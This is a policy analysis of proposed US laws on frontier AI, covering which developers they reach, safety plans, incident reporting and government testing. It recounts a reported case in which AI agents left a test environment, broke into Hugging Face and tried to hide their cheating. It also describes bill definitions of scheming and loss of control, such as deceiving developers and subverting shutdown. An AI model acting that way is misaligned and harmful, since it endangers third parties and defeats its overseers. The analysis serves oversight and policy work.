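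The bill is less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. If a startup lightly fine-tunes a model that another company trained with 10^26 operations, the combined total exceeds the threshold, but it is debatable whether the startup has "trained" a frontier model.

Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending. A large frontier developer has, over the past 36 months, had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Affiliates' revenue and spending count too, but the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition excludes a parent company that owns the developer directly, which is probably a drafting error.

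The sponsors wanted to focus on a few companies. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The June draft had a simpler test, which set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Over three years that is $1.5 billion, thirty times the July figure. July's lower revenue threshold and new spending test extend coverage to heavily funded labs with little revenue.

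A company must meet both tests to enter a tier, which leaves a gap. A lab could spend $9 billion on the world's most powerful model, use it only internally, earn nothing, and still have only the basic duties.

The Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, covers any AI system "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, without dividing systems into tiers. This includes specialized systems that the FRONTIER Act would exclude. S. 2938 also covers people who own or substantially modify such a system, so a company would come under the law just by buying one.

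The AI Kill Switch Act sets its thresholds in dollars rather than computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system if the computing to train it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill might not cover the incident that drew attention to it, in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released that model.

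The effect of a cost threshold also changes over time as computing prices change. On the chips in this report's earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $83 million at an assumed $3 an hour. At that price, a developer would reach the $100 million threshold at about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If prices halved, the developer could use twice as many operations before reaching it.

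### Dangerous abilities

Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines frontier models by capability rather than by size or money. They are models that show, or could be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Combinations of models also count. The phrase about modification matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can retrain them to remove safeguards or add skills.

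An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the government's standards institute would develop the tests for deciding which abilities are dangerous enough for a model to be covered. Its members would include people chosen by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies, and outside experts, some from AI companies. The board would have to meet within 120 days of the bill becoming law, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests. Until they were finished, companies would have to judge for themselves whether their models were covered. A provider could contest the need to register a model.

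### Superintelligence

S. 2938 also defines artificial superintelligence, but would have the Energy Department advise Congress on whether AI systems might reach it rather than ban it. A system would qualify if it could work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people at most kinds of mental work, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control.

The Sanders–Casar bill would make superintelligence illegal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary for their 3 September announcement, gives two tests for superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one. The first is whether it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, wording that closely follows S. 2938. The second is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing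 or undermining the US government.

The definition had changed by the time Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a version covering any AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that matched but did not surpass people at most mental work would meet the performance test in the 3 September summary but not the one in the later version. Developers would need to know which applies, since some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times.

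Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how to measure it. Gizmodo called superintelligence a "nebulous" term. Trump has made its meaning even less clear by telling his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The figure comes from a news article rather than an official summary, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the pause would start at a tenth of the compute threshold in the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938.

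### What the FRONTIER Act means by catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, compute determines which models are covered, and the definition of catastrophic risk sets out which dangers a covered developer must look for and manage.

The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it can arise from developing, storing, using or deploying a model. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

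- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes lawful federal activity, as well as harm that involves both a model and other software if the model didn't contribute materially. It also excludes information that is already public in much the same form, unless the source is another foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse its model's advice on making a weapon by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice.

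The definition largely omits manipulation. Fraud could qualify as theft if a single incident did enough damage, but persuasion itself is not listed. A chatbot that pushed thousands of users toward self-harm over a year would probably fall outside the definition because the harm would be spread over many separate conversations.

### Three invented developers

In this hypothetical example, Alder is a small lab with little revenue that trained its best model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Birch has earned $150 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI over the past three years, and it trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Cedar has earned $60 billion and spent $40 billion over the same period, and it trained its model with 10^27 operations. Cedar sells access to the model and earned more than $500 million from it last year.

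| Bill | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No duties | Publish a safety plan and model reports, report incidents, register and undergo yearly compliance audits | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| S. 2938 | No duties | Join the Energy Department's testing program and supply requested materials | Same as Birch |
| Secure AI Development Act | If the model has dangerous abilities, register it and give the NSA access 21 days before release | Same test and duties | Same test and duties |
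| AI Kill Switch Act | No duties | No duties, because revenue from the model is too low | Keep the ability to shut the system down, and report covered incidents |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause, if the reported 10^25 line is right; later, federal approval before deployment | Same as Alder | Same as Alder |

Birch's classification is the most sensitive to small changes. If it had spent $900 million instead of $1.2 billion, it would drop out of the FRONTIER Act's large tier. It would still have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents, but it would no longer need a safety plan or a yearly audit. Birch would not have counted as a large developer under the June draft's revenue threshold.

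Whether a bill covers Alder depends heavily on what the drafters consider dangerous. If Alder's model were exceptionally good at finding flaws in power station software, the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 would still impose no duties on the company, but Warner's bill probably would. The Sanders–Casar pause would apply even if the model could only do low-risk tasks such as summarizing contracts.

### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

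The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows the figure in advance and an inspector can check it against the company's records. A Utah bill that failed this year also used a compute threshold, starting at 10^26 operations, and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

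Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimated it at about 2 × 10^25. Both models fall below the 10^26 threshold but above the 10^25 threshold reported for the Sanders–Casar pause. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released in 2025, is roughly 4 to 5 × 10^26, above both thresholds. Outside estimates are imprecise, so a regulator would need the developers' own records.

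Compute thresholds become less reliable as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. Five months after Meta released Llama 3.1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and reported that it beat Meta's largest model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek ran. The model size and training data given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the standard rule of thumb, less than a tenth of the total for Meta's model and below every compute threshold in these bills. DeepSeek chose the comparison, and benchmark scores don't measure danger, but a fixed threshold clearly misses increasingly capable models over time.

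A threshold based on training compute also misses small, specialized models. A model trained only on biological data might help someone design a pathogen even if its training took a small fraction of 10^26 operations. The threshold also leaves out computing used after training, although a model can often solve harder problems if its operator lets it run longer.

Supporters can reply that the threshold doesn't need to catch every dangerous model. New abilities are most likely to appear first in the largest training runs, and a simple rule lets regulators concentrate on those. I find this persuasive for new, unexpected abilities, but less so for known dangerous ones that have become cheap to reproduce.

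The bills would give officials limited power to update the compute threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary for AI security would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. Lowering the compute threshold to account for more efficient training would take another act of Congress. S. 2938 would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which could set a lower compute threshold or be based on a model's abilities, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

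Warner's approach avoids a fixed number but is harder to apply. A company can't be sure its model has a dangerous ability until someone tests for it, and a weak test may miss an ability that a determined user later brings out. The company also has a reason not to test thoroughly, since finding such an ability could delay the model's release by three weeks.

A law could combine the approaches by automatically covering models above a compute threshold and allowing smaller models to be added if testers find them dangerous. The FRONTIER Act doesn't allow such additions, and none of the changes that Lau and colleagues list for Trahan's new version would allow them.

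## Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents

The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish some documents and send others to the government confidentially. The table lists its four main disclosure duties. The under secretary would be a new Commerce Department official for AI security. State attorneys general would receive reports only if they opt in.

| Document | Who owes it | Deadline | Who receives it |
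|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (safety plan) | Large and very large developers | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report (model card) | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | The under secretary and state attorneys general |
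| Summary of risks from internal use | Large and very large developers | Every three months, unless the under secretary agrees to another schedule | The under secretary and state attorneys general |

Large developers would also register every year and name their main owners. They could not build or run a frontier model without a current registration. This requirement resembles the licensing Altman proposed in 2023, except that the bill gives the under secretary no grounds for refusing a company, so any developer that registers truthfully and pays the fee could continue.

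### What a safety plan must contain

A frontier AI framework must cover all of a company's frontier models. Much of it concerns risk thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities are dangerous enough to require extra precautions. Cedar, the largest of the three invented developers above, might set its biological threshold at the point where a model gives a biology graduate much more help with a pathogen than a search engine would. Its plan would explain how it tests for that ability, reduces the risk, and uses the results to decide whether to release the model or let its own staff use it.

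The plan must also explain how the company:

- draws on widely accepted national, international and industry practices;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
- identifies and responds to incidents;
- makes sure its own staff follow the plan;
- decides when to revise it.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the plan. The duty to comply matters most because a company that broke the plan could be fined, rather than mainly risking embarrassment as it would under a purely voluntary plan. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough.

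Companies could still change their plans. They would review them at least once a year and publish any new version. A company would have to publish its reasons within 30 days of making a significant change, such as loosening a threshold. It could therefore loosen a threshold without anyone's approval, release a model under the new one and explain the change four weeks later.

### What a model card must say

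The bill's transparency report is a model card with a legally fixed list of contents. Some items are routine, such as a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages and the output type. The report must also give the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on it. The most useful items are the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders took part in them.

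The summary from Rep. Trahan's office says the report would cover a model's capabilities, but the bill's list has no separate entry for them. Dangerous capabilities would appear in the results of the risk assessments. Other capabilities, including persuasion, might not appear at all, because the definition of catastrophic risk largely excludes manipulation. The list doesn't mention training data either.

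The bottom tier also has a gap. A developer must disclose only the risk assessments it carried out under its frontier AI framework, but only large developers need a framework. Under a literal reading, a small lab with a very powerful model could publish a card that lists contact details, languages and intended uses but has no information about the model's dangers. The sponsors probably didn't intend this.

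A company needs a card only when it makes a model available to others, so models it keeps for its own use are exempt. Sharing a model mainly for development or testing doesn't count as release. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons can postpone publication if it gives the under secretary the report by the time of release.

Developers may not knowingly make false or misleading statements in a model card, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban doesn't cover the safety plan.

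### What a company may black out

A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of material it removed, explain why, keep that material for at least five years and send the under secretary an unredacted copy.

Under the bill, a company may redact a licensed verifier's report only as far as is reasonably necessary, and officials can ask the under secretary to review a redaction they consider too broad. Neither rule applies to safety plans or model cards. The under secretary could write standards for justifying redactions, but the bill doesn't require it. The exception for "risk-prevention mechanisms" is especially broad. A safety plan largely describes how a company prevents risk, so a company that used the exception freely might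 publish little more than the plan's headings.

### Four kinds of reportable incident

A developer would have to report any of these critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

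Only the second kind requires harm, which is the bill's most important departure from California's law. California requires companies to report stolen weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to report losing control of a model even if it regained control within an hour and nobody was hurt.

The deception trigger is narrow because it excludes tests and covers only deception that raises the risk of a catastrophe. The exception for tests is sensible, because researchers regularly set up situations that tempt a model to lie, and a federal report each time one does is unnecessary. A model that falsely tells an engineer its code works has deceived its developer but probably hasn't raised the risk of a catastrophe. One that secretly disables the software monitoring it might well have. Many cases will fall between these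 two, and the company makes the first decision about whether they qualify. It also has to detect the deception, which will become harder if, as Hobbhahn told senators, models' written reasoning is becoming difficult to read.

### Deadlines and readers

The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

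An incident report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The under secretary could require more information by regulation. Members of the public could also submit reports, but the under secretary is required to review only those from developers.

The reports would be confidential. The under secretary would send Congress and the president anonymized totals once a year, starting by January 2028. Houchin had objected to keeping incidents like the July escape secret, yet under the bill she cosponsored, the public would learn very little about any particular incident unless the company chose to disclose it.

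The quarterly summaries cover dangers from models a company is using internally, including those it has never released. Hobbhahn asked for requirements covering internal use, about which Congress has little information. Trahan's rewrite would add disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte has not signed on to it, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan released a summary on 19 November and the full text was to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

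### What a late report could cost

A company that broke these rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day the violation continued would count as a new one. The US attorney general or a state attorney general who has opted in could sue for the penalty and ask a court to order the company to comply.

Suppose Cedar concludes at noon on 1 March that it has lost control of a model. Its report is due at noon on 4 March, but it files at noon on 24 March, 20 days late. At $1 million a day, the maximum penalty is $20 million. Cedar's revenue over three years was $60 billion, an average of about $55 million a day, so the penalty would equal roughly nine hours of revenue. If Birch, with revenue of $150 million over the same period, filed just as late, the maximum penalty would equal 40% of its average annual revenue.

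A flat cap therefore deters small companies far more than large ones. Penalties for separate violations can add up, and Cedar would face a second series of daily penalties if it had also ignored its own incident-response plan. Even so, a company rushing to release a model worth billions might see the fine as a minor expense. A court order could worry it more, because defying a court can bring escalating fines and jail for executives.

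### The Hugging Face incident under these rules

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it announced this on 21 July.

The FRONTIER Act would have applied if the model running the agents had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI hasn't given a figure, but a leading company's model in 2026 very likely passed that threshold, since Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 a year earlier was several times as high. The incident rules also cover models in internal use, so they would apply whether or not OpenAI had released the model.

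Two of the bill's triggers plainly don't apply. The agents attacked another company rather than taking OpenAI's weights, and the harm reported so far is well below what the bill counts as catastrophic.

"Loss of control" fits best, since the agents left a closed test environment and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, and most people would call that a loss of control. A one-sentence definition would settle the question, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that it had lost containment but not control, because its staff could still switch the agents off. They might add that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the phrase "evading control", so "loss of control" must mean something else.

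The agents' attempts to hide their cheating, which Painter described to senators, could also meet the deception trigger. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, since this test measured hacking skill and wasn't designed to provoke deception. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the routes to catastrophe the bill lists, but this attack caused far less than the required damage, so the company could have argued either way.

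If OpenAI first had enough information on 20 July, its report to the under secretary would have been due on 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, so the deadline would not have made the news public any sooner. The company would probably not have had to call the police within 24 hours, because a break-in at a software platform doesn't usually threaten anyone's life. Hugging Face, as the victim, would not have had to file a report, though it could have submitted one as a member of the public.

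A legal duty would still have mattered, because OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, five days after the victim had made the intrusion public. Another company might have kept quiet, especially if nobody outside had noticed. Under a legal duty, the under secretary and any state attorney general who had opted in would have received a report in either case.

The week between the attack and OpenAI's discovery is a harder problem. The bill sets a deadline for reporting incidents a company knows about, but not for discovering them, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly could report an attack well after it happened and still meet the deadline. The required section on identifying incidents helps somewhat, since a company that ignored its own monitoring plan would be breaking the law. But if the plan promised little monitoring, the company could follow it and still miss an attack for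 weeks.

### Other disclosure bills

Reps. Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to set standards for what developers disclose about their models, including the sources of their training data, known limitations and the computing power used. The bill covered models according to how widely people used them, not how much computing power went into training. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Legisletter's *AI regulation*, an unofficial guide, lists a Beyer bill with the same name among current proposals.

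Beyer and Eshoo's bill was meant to answer different questions than the FRONTIER Act. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her books, or a hospital checking whether a model has seen enough data on its patients, would learn more from their bill. The FRONTIER Act's risk assessments would be more useful to someone worried about biological weapons. The two bills' disclosures overlap very little, so Congress could require both.

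Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on Senate Commerce, has favored a voluntary approach. In April 2024 she and three colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the government's AI testing institute, now CAISI, a basis in law and directed it to develop voluntary standards. The bill's 2026 version supplied text for the June draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Such a law would improve the government's understanding of AI but would not penalize companies that refused to share information.

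Flaw reporting was also first proposed as voluntary. In September 2024 Beyer, Obernolte and Rep. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. It would have added AI weaknesses to the government's national database of software vulnerabilities and started work on a voluntary system for tracking incidents. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act replaces "Incident" in the title with "Flaw", a broader category, since a researcher can report a weakness before anyone has exploited it. Obernolte's position has changed considerably. Two years after sponsoring a study of voluntary tracking, he introduced a bill with a 72-hour deadline and daily fines.

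Another House bill, introduced on 25 June 2026, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). These reports could warn the government earlier than incident reports would, because a company might find that its model is very good at breaking into networks months before the model breaks into one.

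### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test or delayed a report. Toner said in 2024 that people who report dangerous but legal practices have little protection, a gap that Sen. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act tries to close. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let foreigners acquire the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. Workers who report such a failure would not have to show that the dangerous practice was illegal.

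A worker punished for such a report could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department didn't decide in time, go to federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not make employees sign these rights away, which addresses the restrictive employment agreements that Grassley asked OpenAI about.

The June draft would have banned retaliation against whistleblowers nationwide, and Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office listed the ban among the draft's main safety requirements in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The July bill dropped the ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

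An employee is also a member of the public, so they could still use the confidential channel to report a critical safety incident. But that channel doesn't cover a skipped test or a misleading safety plan, the under secretary could leave the report unread, and the bill would not protect the employee from being fired. Passing Grassley's bill alongside the FRONTIER Act, or restoring the June language, would fix most of these problems.

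### Do the developers write their own rules?

Critics of disclosure bills say the bills let companies evaluate themselves. This is partly true of the FRONTIER Act, which lets each company choose its own risk thresholds. A company could set them so high that none of its models would ever cross one.

The duty to comply gives companies a reason to promise little, because they break the law if they fall short of what they promised. Lawyers will therefore tend to prefer vague plans. A company might replace "we will not release a model that crosses this threshold" with "we will consider the results when deciding on release", which would be almost impossible to violate.

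Trahan's office answered this objection in June by saying that the commerce secretary could set minimum quality standards. The July bill is firmer and requires the under secretary to issue minimum requirements for safety plans within 180 days and review them every year. Requiring every plan to contain a biological threshold would change little unless the rules also specified which abilities the threshold must cover, since that is the most important choice and the company would otherwise make it. The bill allows either approach, and a new office with few experts might well begin with the easier one, requiring only that a threshold exist.

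Publishing safety plans has some value even if the rules are weak. Researchers, journalists and rival companies can compare the plans, and a company with the loosest thresholds in the industry would have to defend them. But this works only if the important parts are not redacted.

### Trade secrets and security holes

Companies worry that these documents could help competitors and attackers. A detailed account of how a developer protects its weights would be useful to anyone planning to steal them, and an incident report could describe a weakness that other companies haven't fixed yet.

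The bill limits public disclosure of sensitive information fairly well. Companies can redact their published documents, incident reports are confidential, and the under secretary must limit access to people who need the information. The government's copies are a greater risk. The under secretary would hold incident reports and unredacted safety plans from every large developer, which would make the office an obvious target for foreign spies. Each state attorney general who opted in would keep another set of incident reports, and some states might have to release them under their own public records laws. The bill allows, but doesn't require, the under secretary to make rules for sending reports to the states securely.

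The bill also exempts licensed verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, but it doesn't exempt incident reports. That act's general exception for confidential business information would probably cover most incident reports, but a company unsure of this might report as little as it could. Extending the bill's exemption to incident reports and requiring states to handle them securely would address most of the concern. The public would lose little access, since most of these reports would probably be withheld anyway.

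### Does reporting prevent anything?

The objection that reporting comes too late is the most serious of the three. An incident report describes something that has already happened, and a safety plan can be published, followed and still be inadequate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The July bill added more, including emergency orders, but its list of topics for a safety plan still includes the security of the weights and nothing specific about containing a model during a test. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, noticed the gap after the Hugging Face incident. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that Subramanyam wanted to add containment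 language and hold a markup in September.

Supporters of reporting usually point to aviation. Pilots in the United States report near misses in confidence, separate investigators examine crashes, and airlines everywhere learn from both. The FRONTIER Act copies only part of this system. Its reporting rules give the under secretary no power to inspect a company's records or interview its staff after an incident, though the office could order a new outside assessment of a very large developer. The rules also don't require the under secretary to warn other developers about a weakness. If Cedar reported that its agents had found a way out of a widely used test environment, Birch might keep using that environment until it read an anonymized summary many months later.

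The ROOT CAUSE Act would supply some of the missing investigators. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, it would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the government's cybersecurity agency. The board would determine what caused major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. A majority of its members would have to approve each investigation. The board would have no enforcement powers, and its findings would not expose anyone to civil or criminal liability, which should make companies more willing to speak openly. Together, the two bills would resemble the aviation system much more closely than either does alone.

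Reports can still prevent harm by prompting officials to use other powers. The under secretary could order that outside assessment, or the commerce secretary could consider suspending the model. Neither can happen if the government doesn't know about the incident, so the bill's stronger provisions depend on reporting. Congress would also learn how often incidents happen, which it doesn't currently know.

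A fall in the number of incident reports could mean that models had become safer or that companies were not looking as hard for problems. Companies would also have nothing to report about a model that had learned to hide its behavior.

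## Mandatory testing by the government

A developer can report only the problems it has noticed, and outsiders can't easily check how hard it looked. Mandatory testing would let government experts look for problems themselves. The two main testing bills now in the Senate would give those experts access to a model but let the company decide whether to release it.

### What S. 2938 would require

Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a covered system would have to take part. Under the U.S. Senate text, the department could request any materials the program needs, including:

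- the system's code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- the software through which it runs;
- details of its training and design.

Anyone holding all of this could copy a frontier model, yet the bill has no rules on how the department must protect it.

Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the weights. The bill has no approval step, so Nextgov's headline, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), overstates the requirement. If Cedar joined the program, supplied everything the department requested, and then learned that its model gives excellent advice on making nerve agents, it could still release the model. It also wouldn't have to wait for the department to finish testing.

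The duty to take part begins before a model is released, when a company takes steps to start a large enough training run and so becomes a covered developer. The department could therefore request materials on a model that the company is still training or using only internally. But the bill sets no schedule for these requests and doesn't require companies to announce their training runs. Deployment is the only fixed checkpoint, and OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face.

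The fine for breaking these rules under S. 2938 is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. That minimum equals the maximum daily penalty under the FRONTIER Act. If Cedar withheld its weights for 20 days, it would owe at least $20 million. Birch, with average revenue of $50 million a year, would owe at least a year's revenue after 50 days.

The bill also lacks a transition period. Its duties would apply from enactment, but the program might not exist for another three months. A company that released a model in that period would have to argue that it could not have joined a program that did not yet exist.

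### What the Energy Department would test for

The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill counts an incident as adverse if it involves any of the following, or an attempt at one:

- a "loss-of-control scenario";
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy of the government will turn the system into a weapon;
- "a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure";
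- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- "scheming behavior".

The bill defines scheming as "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators". Its two examples are a system that hides its true capabilities and objectives, and one that tries to undermine oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

Loss of control has seven alternative definitions, and only the last requires harm. A system qualifies if it "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", breaks its operators' rules, changes its own safety constraints without permission, operates outside its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or is unpredictable in a way that harms humanity.

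The FRONTIER Act leaves loss of control undefined, while S. 2938 defines adverse incidents too broadly. Read literally, its definition includes a chatbot writing 250 words when its user asked for 200, because the chatbot has behaved contrary to its instructions. Every system on the market would have a very high rate of such incidents. The department would have to sort them by severity to learn anything useful, and the bill provides no method for doing so. The definition does clearly cover agents that leave a test environment and attack another company.

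Much of the testing would be adversarial. Red teams would have to try to get around a model's safeguards with techniques that match or exceed the jailbreaks the department expects in real use. Where feasible, outside experts would also run classified assessments. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safeguards, and the program would recommend ways to contain the system.

Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", according to Nextgov. That is plausible for Congress, but the public might learn very little, because much of the testing would be classified and the bill doesn't require the department to publish any results.

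The department would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment. If setting up the program took the full 90 days, about nine months would remain for testing, analysis and writing. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licenses outright in 2023, whereas this bill would leave the department to design them. The program would also develop options, including "potential nationalization", for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

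The department would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. S. 2938 is easier to defend as a temporary way to gather evidence than as protection against a dangerous release. Its statement of purpose emphasizes providing data to Congress.

### Earlier testing bills

Thune and Klobuchar's Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of November 2023 sorted AI systems by use. Companies deploying "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, would have sent transparency reports to the Commerce Department. "Critical-impact" systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, would have needed certification, but companies would have certified their own compliance with the department's standards. The bill would therefore have given the government a much smaller role in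 testing than S. 2938 would. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it never received a floor vote.

That same month, Sens. Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to build up the government's own expertise. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. It would have created at least eight research centers at the national laboratories and trained or hired at least 500 researchers. A risk program would have listed dangerous abilities, including deceiving a human operator and acting alone against human intentions. These resemble what S. 2938 calls scheming and loss of control. But the bill mainly governed the department's own work and would not have required companies to submit models.

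In December 2024, Sens. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Under the bill, a new office in the Commerce Department would have written an evaluation for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have run the evaluation themselves and sent in the results. Hassan's office calls this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* and compares the review to CFIUS, the federal committee that examines foreign investments for security risks.

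The office could then review the model for up to 90 days and ban its deployment if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A company could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a banned model would face up to 10 years in prison.

The narrow list of risks made the bill's tests more manageable. The office would first have set a baseline for how far a person could get toward creating such a threat without the model. The evaluation would then have measured how much the model added. S. 2938 has no equivalent baseline.

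The senators had published their ideas months earlier, and *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, invited comments by 17 May. But they introduced the bill only 15 days before the 118th Congress ended, and Romney was about to retire. Both this bill and the Energy Department bill lapsed on 3 January 2025.

### Warner's two bills

Warner's Secure AI Development Act is now S. 5061, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, would host the risk board and keep a public registry of frontier models, while the NSA would do the testing. The bill may give testing to the NSA because Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the agency.

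At least 21 days before release, a provider would give the NSA's AI security center access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The center would also open a secure test bed to other agencies, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. A power company, for instance, could see what a new model might do to its systems before attackers had access to the model. None of the other testing bills gives potential victims such early warning, though three weeks is a short time to test an industrial system, let alone repair it.

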